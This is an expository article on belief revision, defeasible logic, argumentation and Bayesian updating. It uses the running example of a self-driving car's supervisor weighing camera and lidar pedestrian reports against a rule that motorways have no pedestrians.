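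How firmly an agent believes a sentence after an observation should depend partly on what it believed before. Boutilier and colleagues relay this point from Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl, who raise it as an objection to a simpler rule, also due to Spohn, in which the agent accepts a sentence to a chosen degree. That rule ties the observation directly to the strength of the resulting belief. If engineers used the detector's confidence score as that strength, a score of 0.9 on the motorway would lead to the same belief in a pedestrian however rare pedestrians were.

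### Whether enough reports can establish an anomaly

With ranks, the supervisor can learn that an anomaly is real. Once the totals are tied at 5, one more report from an independent sensor will make it believe there is a pedestrian, provided a false report from that sensor has a rank of at least 1. Boutilier and colleagues prove a general version of this for "credible" observations, meaning those that are more plausible in every world where their content is true than in any world where it is false. If all observations are credible, an agent that has no opinion about a sentence will believe it after one report. An agent that disbelieves the sentence will believe it after enough repeated reports, as long as some series of observations could have made it plausible.

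That last condition fails if an engineer enters the motorway rule as a hard rule. The pedestrian then has rank ∞, which no finite number of reports can overcome.

The strength of a report as evidence also depends on how readily the detector gives the same report in other worlds. A detector might report "pedestrian" more often than "no pedestrian" when it faces a person, but report "pedestrian" even more often when it faces a road sign. Each "pedestrian" report would then make a sign more plausible relative to a person. Boutilier and colleagues construct a similar case in which an agent becomes more confident that a sentence is false each time it observes the sentence.

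Repeated frames from one camera create the opposite danger, because a reflection that causes a false detection in one frame will probably cause another in the next. The simplest version of the theory instead assumes that each report depends only on the state of the world and not on earlier reports. Two camera frames would then give a total of 5 for "pedestrian" and 6 for "nobody there", so any false detection that lasted two frames would convince the supervisor.

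The engineer can fix this by adding the reflection to the description of the world. Suppose "nobody there, but a reflection that looks like a person" has rank 3, and the camera reports a pedestrian whenever such a reflection is in view. However many frames arrive, the totals stay at 5 for a pedestrian and 3 for a reflection. The camera's reports are no longer credible in the technical sense, so repeating them can't establish whether a pedestrian is there, and the supervisor needs a sensor that can distinguish a reflection from a person.

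If false reports are impossible, they have rank ∞ and the success postulate holds again. In this theory, a supervisor that always trusts its sensors assumes they are never wrong.

### Refusing a report or suspending belief

Another family of theories filters new information before applying AGM revision. Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues introduced one such theory, credibility-limited revision, in 2001. If a sentence *α* belongs to a set *C* of credible sentences, the agent revises by it as usual. Otherwise, the agent keeps its beliefs unchanged. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces (including supplementary material)* (Sauerwald, 2024) lists the postulates of a later version. "Relative success" replaces success and requires the agent either to believe the new information or to keep its old beliefs. Vacuity remains, so the supervisor still accepts any report that is consistent with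 its beliefs. The filter therefore cannot reject a false report of a pedestrian on a city street if the supervisor had no prior belief about whether anyone was there.

On the motorway, if *C* contains "there is a pedestrian on the carriageway", the supervisor believes every such report, including the false ones. Otherwise it rejects them all, and if *C* is fixed, it can never learn that a pedestrian is really there, however many reports it receives. The filter checks only the content of a report, not which sensor sent it or how many others agree.

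The credible set can change. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) calls the beliefs an agent would accept after a revision its "scope", and examines how this scope can change over repeated revisions. A supervisor could widen its scope after several refusals. But to know when that is justified, it would need a record of the refused reports and how reliable they were, which the ranks already provide.

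Two-level credibility-limited revision adds a middle option. Garapa and colleagues use two sets, *C*_H for highly credible sentences and *C*_L for less credible ones:

- If *α* is in *C*_H, the result is *K* ∗ *α*, and the supervisor believes *α*.
- If *α* is in *C*_L, the result is (*K* ∗ *α*) ∩ *K*. The supervisor stops believing that *α* is false but does not start believing that it is true.
- If *α* is in neither set, the result is *K*.

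With the camera's report in *C*_L, the supervisor stops believing that the carriageway is empty but does not come to believe that there is a pedestrian. This resembles the 5 against 5 tie, but it is less stable. Vacuity holds in the version that Garapa and colleagues construct from possible worlds, so the supervisor will believe a second report of a pedestrian, which no longer contradicts its beliefs, even if the report comes from the next frame of the same camera. This lets the supervisor learn that an anomaly is real, but two false frames will also convince it. If the second frame shows an empty carriageway instead, the supervisor goes back to believing that the carriageway is empty.

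### Waiting for an explanation

A report may become easier to believe once there is an explanation for it. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example of someone who says that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. A listener may reject this at first, but accept it on learning that the King visited a local school. Earlier forms of credibility-limited revision do not allow for this, because they require everything that follows from a credible sentence to be credible too. "The King visited a school and had lunch with my nephew" could then be credible only if the lunch was credible on its own.

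Booth and Varzinczak drop this requirement and use an ordering called a biorder. Each possible world gets a lower rank and an upper rank. To revise by a report, the supervisor considers only the worlds where the report is true. It finds the lowest upper rank among them and keeps the worlds whose lower rank is no higher than that. If no world is left, it discards the report. Here is a small motorway example with made-up ranks.

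| State of the road | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian, no breakdown | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian, breakdown | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian, breakdown | 3 | 3 |
| Pedestrian, no breakdown | 4 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the upper rank is below the lower one, which means that state does not cohere with the supervisor's beliefs. If the camera reports only a pedestrian, the two pedestrian rows count. Their lowest upper rank is 2, and both lower ranks exceed it, so the supervisor discards the report. If the report is "a pedestrian and a breakdown", only the third row counts. Its lower rank does not exceed its upper rank (both are 3), so the supervisor believes the report.

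The supervisor can therefore learn about an anomaly that comes with an explanation, but not about one that comes without. In this theory, if two sentences are both credible, then so is the claim that at least one of them is true. "There is a pedestrian" is equivalent to "there is a pedestrian with a breakdown or a pedestrian without one". If the supervisor refuses the plain report but accepts it with a breakdown, it must refuse "a pedestrian without a breakdown". Booth and Varzinczak find this plausible for the lunch with the King. On the motorway, the supervisor will wrongly veto the report whenever somebody has simply wandered onto the road, and further reports of the same thing will not help.

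### Accepting part of a report

Sometimes the supervisor has good reason to believe one part of a report and doubt another. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, describes a patient whose doctor diagnoses a throat infection and remarks that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark. Hunter represents this trust by dividing the possible states of the world into groups. The patient trusts the doctor to tell which group the real state belongs to, but not to distinguish between states in the same group. Before revising their beliefs, the patient weakens the doctor's statement so that if it allows one state in a group, it allows them all.

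Suppose the supervisor trusts the camera to detect people but not to tell the carriageway from the hard shoulder. It weakens "a pedestrian on the carriageway" to "a pedestrian on the carriageway or the hard shoulder", and then chooses the hard shoulder because it is more plausible. This is right if the camera has misplaced somebody standing on the hard shoulder. But if the person is on the carriageway, the supervisor correctly believes that someone is there but gets their location wrong, and more frames from the same camera won't correct this. A report from a sensor that it trusts on location would correct the error immediately. However, the supervisor would accept that sensor's false reports just as readily, because Hunter's method becomes ordinary AGM revision when trust is complete.

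Hunter also gives trust a degree, which helps when sources contradict each other. If the supervisor's trust in the camera to tell a pedestrian from an empty road is 3 and its trust in the second sensor is 2, it believes the camera when they disagree. It does not add the degrees together, so it would still believe the camera over three sensors with a trust of 2 each. It also does not weigh the degrees against the motorway rule, which only helps it choose among the states that the reports leave open.

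Hunter and Delgrande also rank observations by reliability. If the observations can't all be true given the actions that have occurred, the agent keeps the more reliable ones and discards others. One highly reliable observation can outweigh any number of less reliable ones. When they need a specific ranking, they treat later observations as more reliable, so the agent again believes the latest report. They adopt this convention to simplify their examples and acknowledge that others have criticised it.

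On the motorway, this method handles a disagreement between two sensors but not one between a sensor and a default rule. If the rule is just an initial belief, a single camera report overrides it, so the supervisor believes in phantom pedestrians as well as real ones. If the engineer has built the rule into the description of what is possible, the supervisor discards the report and any later ones that agree with it, even when the pedestrian is real.

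Aravanis and Koutras apply partial acceptance to updates. For each state that might be the real one, their selective credibility-limited update replaces the new information with a weaker sentence if no credible outcome satisfies all of it. In their example, a robot is told to put a cup on a table and fill it, but the cup may be broken. With standard update, the robot can end up believing that the cup is both broken and full. One earlier credibility-limited method drops the possibility that the cup was broken, and another leaves the broken cup on the floor. With selective credibility-limited update, the robot concludes that a broken cup would end up on the table, empty.

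If the camera reported that a pedestrian had stepped onto the carriageway and crossed ten metres in a tenth of a second, this would let the supervisor accept the pedestrian and reject the speed, where an all-or-nothing filter would reject both. But whether the supervisor can learn about the anomaly still depends on which changes the engineer decided in advance to count as credible. If stepping onto the carriageway is one of them, the supervisor must accept a report of it in full, however unreliable the camera is. If it isn't, more reports won't make it credible.

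### Keeping success for sensor readings

These theories drop or restrict the success postulate because the inputs to their revisions are claims about the road. There is a good case for keeping the postulate and using sensor readings as the input instead. Boutilier and colleagues accept that success may be reasonable when the new information describes only a sensor reading. The supervisor has little reason to doubt that the camera reported a pedestrian, even if it has strong reasons to doubt that one is there.

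With this input, ordinary AGM revision can give the same results as the ranks above, provided each possible world describes both the road and the sensor readings. A world with a camera report and a pedestrian has rank 5, and a world with a camera report but no pedestrian has rank 3. When the supervisor revises by "the camera reported a pedestrian", it chooses the most plausible world containing that report, which has no pedestrian. It therefore accepts the report as an event, as the success postulate requires, but still believes that nobody is there. After it revises by both sensors' reports, worlds with and without a pedestrian are tied at rank 5.

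This also keeps the latest report from automatically taking precedence. "The camera reported a pedestrian in frame 1" and "the camera reported an empty road in frame 2" can both be true, so the supervisor keeps both. It also keeps reports that contradict a confident rule. The supervisor may attribute the first such report to a sensor error, but the report stays in the belief set and counts when the next one arrives. Credibility-limited revision with a fixed credible set keeps no such record of a refused report.

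The drawback is that the engineer has to model how readings relate to the road, including how often each detector errs and which errors tend to occur together. Boutilier and colleagues note that sensor noise generally makes this relationship complicated. A software fault might also corrupt a message on its way from the camera, or an attacker might insert a false one. To allow for these cases, the supervisor should be able to withdraw even the conclusion "the camera reported a pedestrian", and the success postulate should apply only to "a message arrived that appears to come from the camera".

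## Using rules that allow exceptions

A supervisor that takes "the camera reported a pedestrian" as input must still infer from that report what is on the road. An engineer can write this inference as a rule that if the camera reports a pedestrian, there normally is one. Like the rule against pedestrians on motorways, this rule has exceptions.

Classical logic handles such rules badly because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If "nobody is on the carriageway" follows from "this is a motorway", it still follows after ten sensors have reported a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that many exceptions are ones we have not met and may not be able to imagine, so the engineer can't expect to write them all into the rule. Nonmonotonic reasoning allows a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion on learning more.

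### Reiter's default rules

Reiter, whose theory of diagnosis was discussed earlier, also devised default logic in 1980. A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent. If the supervisor accepts the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything else it believes, it may accept the consequent. In the most common kind of default, the justification and the consequent are the same. Written this way, the motorway rule lets the supervisor conclude that nobody is on a carriageway if it accepts that the carriageway belongs to a motorway and the conclusion is consistent with its other beliefs.

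Suppose the engineer writes the camera rule in the same way and the camera reports a pedestrian. If the supervisor applies the motorway rule first, "there is a pedestrian" is no longer consistent with its beliefs, so the camera rule cannot apply. If it applies the camera rule first, the motorway rule cannot apply. Default logic calls the two resulting stable sets of beliefs extensions, and people usually interpret it as letting the reasoner choose either one, but a supervisor needs a reason for its choice. John Horty later added priorities among defaults.

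### How defeasible logic settles a collision

Defeasible logic has priorities built in. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe its five ingredients, shown here with examples from the motorway:

- Facts are statements beyond dispute, such as "the camera reports a pedestrian".
- Strict rules are hard rules. "A point on the carriageway is not on the hard shoulder" becomes *carriageway → ¬hard shoulder*.
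- Defeasible rules are defaults, which fail if there is contrary evidence that is at least as strong. The camera rule becomes *camera ⇒ pedestrian*.
- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never establish one. "If a vehicle has stopped, there might be a pedestrian" becomes *stopped vehicle ⤳ pedestrian*. It can stop the supervisor from concluding that nobody is there, but it can't show that somebody is.
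- The superiority relation, written >, says which of two rules wins. It matters only between rules with opposite conclusions.

The logic has two levels of proof. A definite proof uses only facts and strict rules, and no other evidence can defeat it. If a statement *q* has no definite proof, the supervisor can still prove it defeasibly when three conditions hold:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for *q* applies, meaning that the supervisor can prove everything the rule requires.
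2. The supervisor has established that there is no definite proof of ¬*q*.
3. Every rule for ¬*q*, including any defeater, either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for *q* that does apply.

In the third condition, different supporting rules can defeat different opposing rules. Antoniou and colleagues give the example of a platypus. It is a monotreme and has fur, which suggests that it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which suggests that it isn't. If the monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, the platypus is a mammal, even if neither of those higher-ranked rules outranks both opposing rules.

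### The motorway rule as a strict rule and as a default

Here are the rules for the running example. The motorway rule has two versions, and the supervisor uses only one at a time.

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Motorway rule, strict version | *motorway → ¬pedestrian* |
| Motorway rule, default version | *motorway ⇒ ¬pedestrian* |
| Camera rule | *camera ⇒ pedestrian* |
| Confirmation rule | *camera, second sensor ⇒ pedestrian* |

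The engineer also ranks the rules, placing the motorway rule above the camera rule and the confirmation rule above the motorway rule. The motorway rule should therefore override a report from the camera alone, but a confirmed report should override the motorway rule.

In the strict version, "motorway" is a fact, so the strict rule definitely proves ¬*pedestrian* even when both sensors report a pedestrian. This proof prevents the supervisor from meeting the second condition for proving *pedestrian* defeasibly. The confirmation rule applies and outranks the motorway rule, but this does not affect the result. The supervisor concludes that there is no pedestrian and, as with any hard rule, more reports would not change that.

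However, a conclusion drawn from a strict rule is only as certain as the rule's premises. Suppose the supervisor has used a defeasible rule about its map to infer that it is on a motorway. It then has no definite proof of ¬*pedestrian*, and Antoniou and colleagues explain that the logic treats the strict rule just like a defeasible one. The confirmation rule therefore overrides it. The supervisor concludes that it is on a motorway and that a pedestrian is there too, even though its strict rule excludes that combination. Antoniou and colleagues admit that this treatment may look counterintuitive.

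In the default version, if only the camera has reported, the motorway rule applies and there is no definite proof of a pedestrian. Two rules oppose the motorway rule, but the camera rule, which applies, is weaker, and the confirmation rule does not apply because the second sensor has reported nothing. All three conditions hold, so the supervisor concludes that nobody is there.

When the second sensor also reports a pedestrian, the confirmation rule applies. There is no definite proof that the road is empty, because the motorway rule is no longer strict. The motorway rule is the only opposing rule and is weaker than the confirmation rule, so the supervisor concludes that there is a pedestrian.

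A stopped vehicle makes a pedestrian more likely, so the engineer can also add the defeater *stopped vehicle ⤳ pedestrian* and a context rule, *camera, stopped vehicle ⇒ pedestrian*, which outranks the motorway rule. If a vehicle has stopped but no sensor has reported a pedestrian, the defeater blocks the motorway rule and no rule for *pedestrian* applies, so the supervisor draws no conclusion about whether a pedestrian is there. If the camera does report a pedestrian, the context rule overrides the motorway rule, and the supervisor accepts a report that it would have rejected if no vehicle had stopped.

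| What the supervisor knows, besides being on a motorway | Strict version | Default version |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reports a pedestrian | Nobody there | Nobody there |
| Both sensors report a pedestrian | Nobody there | Pedestrian |
| Stopped vehicle, no report | Nobody there | Undecided |
| Stopped vehicle, camera reports a pedestrian | Nobody there | Pedestrian |

### Rebutting a report and undercutting it

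The motorway rule opposes the camera's report by giving a reason to think that nobody is there, whereas a wet lens gives a reason to distrust the report. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates the difference with an ornithologist, Herbert, who says that not all swans are white. Having seen many white swans and no others is a reason to think Herbert's conclusion is false, which makes it a rebutting defeater. A reliable friend's statement that Herbert is incompetent is an undercutting defeater. It removes the reason for believing Herbert but gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since he may be right by accident.

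"No pedestrian can be there" therefore rebuts the camera's report, while "the lens is wet" undercuts it. A wet lens is a much better reason for ignoring the report. If water on the lens makes the camera report pedestrians equally often whether or not anyone is there, the report carries no information about the road, so the supervisor loses nothing by discarding it.

The motorway rule does not change how reliable the camera is. A camera with a clean lens rarely reports a pedestrian on an empty road, whether on a motorway or elsewhere. The supervisor may reasonably conclude that the road is probably empty, because pedestrians are so rare on motorways, but it should keep the report. If it discards the report and the second sensor then detects a pedestrian too, the confirmation rule will not apply, and the car will drive on towards a real person.

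The two reasons also lead the supervisor to ignore different reports. While the lens is wet, it ignores the camera's pedestrian reports on every kind of road, and it can use them again once the lens is clean. If it applies the motorway rule, it ignores only reports of pedestrians on motorways, but it would need those reports to discover that the rule has an exception.

Pollock points out that rebutting, unlike undercutting, is symmetrical. If the motorway rule is a reason to doubt the report, the report is also a reason to doubt that the road is empty, so the supervisor needs another reason to favour the rule. A wet lens undercuts the report of a pedestrian, but the report is no reason to think that the lens is dry.

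This assumes separate evidence that the lens is wet, such as a rain sensor reading. If the supervisor infers that the camera is faulty because it reported a pedestrian on a motorway, it is just applying the motorway rule again. A wet lens also isn't evidence that the road is empty. Once the supervisor discards the camera's report, it concludes from the motorway rule that nobody is there, without a working camera to confirm it.

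To undercut the camera's report in defeasible logic, the engineer can change the camera rule to *camera, clear view ⇒ pedestrian*, then add a default that the view is clear and a stronger rule that it is not clear when the lens is wet. When the lens is wet, the supervisor cannot prove "clear view", so the camera rule does not apply. Rules for the second sensor are unaffected. This is better than using the defeater *wet lens ⤳ ¬pedestrian*, which attacks the conclusion and so would also count against a pedestrian reported by the second sensor, whose view is clear. The confirmation rule also needs the "clear view" condition, or the supervisor would still count the camera's worthless report as confirmation.

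The supervisor must also record which beliefs came from the camera. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) discusses the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's claim that an undercutting defeater works only together with a belief about what the original belief was based on. Whether or not this is true of people, it is true of a supervisor that has stored "there is a pedestrian" without recording its source. If such a supervisor learns that the lens is wet, it has no reason to withdraw the belief.

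### Argument graphs and unresolved ties

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), Phan Minh Dung proposed a simpler way to represent such disputes. Each argument is a point in a graph, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. The graph leaves out the content of the arguments and whether an attack rebuts or undercuts.

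The grounded reading is the most cautious of several ways to decide which arguments to accept. It starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Any argument left over is undecided.

The table starts with two arguments, one from the camera's report and one from the motorway rule, and neither has priority over the other. It then adds two more, one at a time.

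| Argument added | What it attacks | What the grounded reading accepts |
|---|---|---|
| "The camera reports a pedestrian" and "this is a motorway" | Each other | Neither |
| "The lens is wet" | The camera argument | The lens argument and the motorway argument |
| "The rain sensor is broken" | The lens argument | Only the argument that the rain sensor is broken |

In the top row, every argument has an attacker, so the procedure never starts and the supervisor believes neither side. Pollock recommends the same for people. If one reliable person says it is raining and another equally reliable one says it is not, we should form no belief about the weather. Under a bolder reading of the graph, the supervisor accepts either the camera argument or the motorway argument, and these two choices are much like the two extensions in Reiter's logic. In the bottom row, the lens argument is defeated, so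 the original tie returns.

In standard defeasible logic, a tie over whether there is a pedestrian can lead the car to carry on as though the road were clear. Suppose the supervisor has a default to keep the car's speed, and a stronger rule not to keep it if there is a pedestrian. The tie means that the supervisor cannot prove *pedestrian*, so the stronger rule does not apply and the supervisor concludes that the car should keep its speed.

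*A flexible framework for defeasible logics* calls this behaviour ambiguity blocking and describes an alternative, ambiguity propagation. With propagation, an unresolved case for a pedestrian blocks the conclusion that the car should keep its speed. The supervisor draws fewer conclusions, which may be preferable when a wrong one would be harmful. Dung's grounded reading also leaves the speed undecided here. In *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*, Governatori, Maher and colleagues show that both kinds of defeasible logic have a graph-based account.

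*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) lets an engineer use different standards of proof for different conclusions. In its legal example, nobody can determine whether a defendant was responsible. The logic propagates this ambiguity when deriving conclusions about guilt but blocks it when deriving conclusions about compensation. A supervisor could likewise propagate ambiguity when deciding whether to keep the vehicle's speed and block it when deciding what to display to the passengers.

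### ErgoAI and robot laws

*Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (Kifer and Swift, 2026) describes ErgoAI, an open-source system that supports this kind of reasoning and has applications in software assurance, financial compliance, tax accounting and legal reasoning. A rule becomes defeasible when its author gives it a tag. The author can then state that two tagged rules oppose each other, that one overrides the other, or that some condition cancels a rule. The system adds a hidden condition to every defeasible rule, so the rule produces its conclusion only if nothing has defeated it.

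The confirmation rule should override the motorway rule. A wet lens should only cancel the camera rule, because it is not evidence that the road is empty.

ErgoAI comes with about a dozen "argumentation theories", which specify how to handle conflicts between rules. Under the default one, if two rules oppose each other and neither overrides the other, both conclusions fail, so the supervisor would conclude neither "pedestrian" nor "no pedestrian". An alternative called RefuteCLP keeps both, and Kifer and Swift suggest treating the result as a local inconsistency. This could help a supervisor because the contradiction stays visible and other rules can respond to it, for instance by triggering another observation. But any rule that checked only for "no pedestrian" would still apply despite the contradiction.

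*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of defeasible logic with operators for obligation and permission to control a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One law prohibits the cube from entering the centre cell, but another, with higher priority, permits it when a sign is green. If the cube enters the centre illegally, the robot must move it out.

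The robot discarded any planned move that it predicted would put the cube in an illegal position. It obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, nearly six times as often as a robot without the laws. When the researchers gave it the cube's true position, the figure rose to 93%, so most of the violations came from errors in predicting or perceiving the cube's position. These errors also wrongly triggered the duty to leave the centre cell. The cube was not in the centre in 68 of the 129 cases where the duty came into force.

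Priorities between laws cannot fix this, because the false information is entered as a fact and defeasible logic does not allow facts to be overridden. The motorway encoding avoids this by treating only the camera's report as a fact. Waldner and colleagues instead added a safety margin around the cube's predicted position. With a 4-centimetre margin, on cells about 13 centimetres wide, the robot obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs.

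Measured compliance also depended on how the law was interpreted. The robot complied in 94.8% of runs when the researchers checked only whether the cube's centre entered the forbidden cell, but in 65.5% of the same runs when they counted any part of the cube. The legal reasoning was fast enough to be practical, taking 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per action.

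### Who sets the priorities, and what they leave out

The main objection to these systems is that somebody has to supply the priorities, and a priority ignores how strong the evidence is. In the motorway example, the confirmed report won because the engineer wrote "confirmation rule > motorway rule". It would have won whether the second sensor gave a false alarm once in 100 encounters or once in five. With the ranks in the previous section, the same two reports produced a tie.

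These rules don't accumulate evidence either. Suppose the engineer writes a separate rule for each sensor, ranks each of them below the motorway rule, and leaves out the confirmation rule. The motorway rule then wins even if ten sensors report a pedestrian, because the third condition for a proof requires a single stronger rule. To take agreement between sensors into account, the engineer has to write rules for combinations of them, and ten sensors form 45 pairs.

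Pollock accepts that this is a gap. We should believe a much more reliable witness over a less reliable one, but Pollock's basic theory works correctly only when all reasons are equally strong. Pollock extended it in 1995 to cover reasons of different strengths, later decided that the extension was wrong, and proposed another in 2002.

Many systems derive some priorities from the rules themselves, using the principle of specificity, by which a rule with more specific conditions beats a more general one. A rule about a motorway with a stopped vehicle would then beat a rule about motorways in general. But "on a motorway, if the camera reports a pedestrian, there is one" is also more specific than the general motorway rule, so specificity would make every camera report win, which amounts to always trusting the sensor. The Stanford Encyclopedia article notes that Pollock accepts the principle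 only for certain statistical generalisations.

Priorities can also come from written sources. *LOGicalThought* (2025) uses a language model to turn guidelines into ErgoAI rules, including statements about which rule overrides which. This could work well for the motorway regulations, which list their own exceptions, but they don't specify how a particular camera ranks against the ban on pedestrians. Language models also make mistakes in this kind of reasoning. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,440 problems, some of which require finding priorities that would produce a given result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45% of the problems completely.

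The supervisor can also revise its priorities. Horty's version of default logic has rules about the weights of other rules, so a wet lens can lower the camera rule's weight until the rule no longer applies. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) studies how to change the superiority relation. With either approach, the supervisor still needs evidence about which way to change the priorities.

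Other researchers attach numbers to the statements. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) grades both the strength of evidence and the degree of conflict, and suggests self-driving cars with several sensors as an application. In this kind of logic, the plausibility of a possible state of the world depends on the strongest statement it violates. Suppose "nobody is there" has strength 0.8 and a sensor's "there is a pedestrian" has strength 0.6. A state with a pedestrian then has a possibility of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and an empty road has 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The supervisor can therefore compare a strong report with a weak one, but agreement between equally strong sensors still makes no difference. If a second sensor also reports a pedestrian with strength 0.6, the empty road stays at 0.4.

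Probabilities let agreement count, but Pollock argues against using them for reasoning in general. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.37, so a reasoner could hardly ever combine many premises. Someone with just 300 beliefs might also need about 10⁹⁰ conditional probabilities, far too many to store. These are reasonable grounds for using defeasible rules across a large body of knowledge, such as a traffic code. They are much weaker grounds for using them in a dispute between two sensors and one rule, where a handful of measured error rates may be enough.

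## Weighing the report against the rule with probabilities

A dispute between two sensors and one rule involves only a few quantities, and an engineer can try to measure them all. With those measurements, the engineer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much each report should change the supervisor's belief.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

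The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A pedestrian is present in 1 in 100,000 encounters, so the odds start at 1 to 99,999. The motorway rule enters the calculation through this figure. Each report then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

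*likelihood ratio = P(report if a pedestrian is there) ÷ P(report if nobody is there)*

The camera's ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950. After its report, the odds are 950 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.9%. Counting encounters gives the same answer. Out of 10 million encounters, 100 have a pedestrian, and the camera reports 95 of them. It also gives a false report once in 1,000 empty encounters, or about 10,000 times in total, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its reports are true.

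If the second sensor's errors are independent of the camera's, its report has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the two ratios gives 85,500, which raises the probability to about 46%. If the second sensor instead reports nothing, the ratio is about 0.1, because it misses 10% of real pedestrians and correctly reports nothing in 99% of empty encounters. The probability is then 0.1%.

The ranking functions described earlier left the two sides tied after both reports, but probabilities make finer distinctions. If the second sensor's false-report rate were 0.02 instead of 0.01, its rank would still round to 2, but the probability of a pedestrian would be 30%. At a rate of 0.005, the probability would be 63%.

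The starting odds should reflect what the supervisor knows about this stretch of road. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1 in 1,000 encounters where a car has stopped. One camera report then raises the probability of a pedestrian to about 49%. If the supervisor thinks there is only an even chance that the stopped car is really there, the probability is about 32%. Under the defeasible rules of the previous section, the engineer's priorities made the supervisor conclude that there was a pedestrian both when a second sensor agreed and when a car had stopped. On these numbers, both conclusions are slightly more likely to be false than true. It may still be right to brake at 46%, or even at 0.9%, depending on how serious each mistake would be.

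### Sensors that fail together

The 46% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two sensors err independently. A high-visibility jacket hanging on a traffic cone could fool both, because the camera detects colours associated with road workers and the lidar detects a solid upright object. The calculation should therefore use the probability that the lidar reports a pedestrian when the camera has already done so falsely.

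| Share of the camera's false reports that the second sensor repeats | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability of a pedestrian after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 90 | 46% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.8% |

In the bottom row, the second sensor's agreement with the camera makes a pedestrian slightly less likely, because the second sensor repeats all of the camera's false reports but only 90% of its true ones.

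The engineer has to test the sensors together to find out which row applies. Separate tests would not show this, because the camera gives so few false reports that the second sensor could repeat half of them and still have an overall false-report rate of 0.01. In 20,000 empty encounters, independent sensors would both report a pedestrian about 0.2 times on average. If the second sensor repeated half of the camera's false reports, both would report one about 10 times.

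*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar by their cause. Several causes can affect all three, including mud or insects on the protective surface and water leaking into the housing. These are more likely to blind a sensor than to make it report people who aren't there, so they mainly weaken the evidence that nobody is there when a sensor reports nobody. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody has systematically catalogued how different faults interact when they occur together, so an engineer cannot look up the figure for the table. The researchers have released software that adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded sensor data, which could help the engineer estimate that figure.

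Successive frames from one camera are an extreme case, because they can contain the same reflection. If the supervisor treated two frames as independent, it would multiply 950 by 950 and compute a 90% probability of a pedestrian, although the second frame's true ratio may be close to 1.

### Rules with a probability of 1

If an engineer enters the motorway rule as a hard rule, "nobody is there" has a probability of 1 and the odds of a pedestrian are zero. Multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, so no number of reports can change the odds, just as with an infinite rank.

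Unlike a probability of zero, a very small probability can be raised by evidence. If the odds of a pedestrian start at about 1 in a billion, three independent reports with the camera's likelihood ratio of 950 bring the probability to 46%, and a fourth brings it to 99.9%. An engineer who is nearly certain of a rule can therefore give exceptions a tiny probability, and the supervisor can still learn that one exists. Zero is appropriate only for exceptions to statements that no observation should overturn, such as sound definitions.

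### When the disagreement is about a quantity

A report may also contradict a rule by degree. Suppose a car has broken down, and the supervisor has a default that stranded drivers stand near the barrier at the edge of the hard shoulder. The default predicts that the driver is 0 metres from the barrier, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The hard shoulder is 3.5 metres wide, and the left-hand lane is beyond it. The camera reports the driver 6 metres from the barrier, in the lane, and its position errors also have a standard deviation of 1 metre.

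If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Bayes' rule places the driver at 3 metres and gives a probability of about 76% that the driver is on the hard shoulder. But 3 metres is three standard deviations from either source's estimate. The combined estimate is also exactly as certain as it would have been if the camera had agreed with the rule, because in this model its spread does not depend on the camera's reading.

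O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review 50 years of research on resolving conflicts between sources of information. They call a compromise unrealistic when it conflicts with the sources it came from. The remedy is a distribution with heavier tails, whose probability falls more slowly far from the centre. With such a distribution, the supervisor wholly or partly rejects one of the sources as the conflict becomes more extreme.

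The Cauchy distribution is a common heavy-tailed distribution. Its curve is bell-shaped, but with a scale of 1, its height 6 units from the centre is still 1/37 of the peak, compared with about 1/66,000,000 for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the driver's estimated position when one or both of the normal distributions are replaced by a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 metre.

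| Distribution for the rule | Distribution for the camera's error | Driver's estimated distance from the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3 m |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.35 m |
| Cauchy | Normal | 5.65 m |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two peaks, near 0.2 m and 5.8 m |

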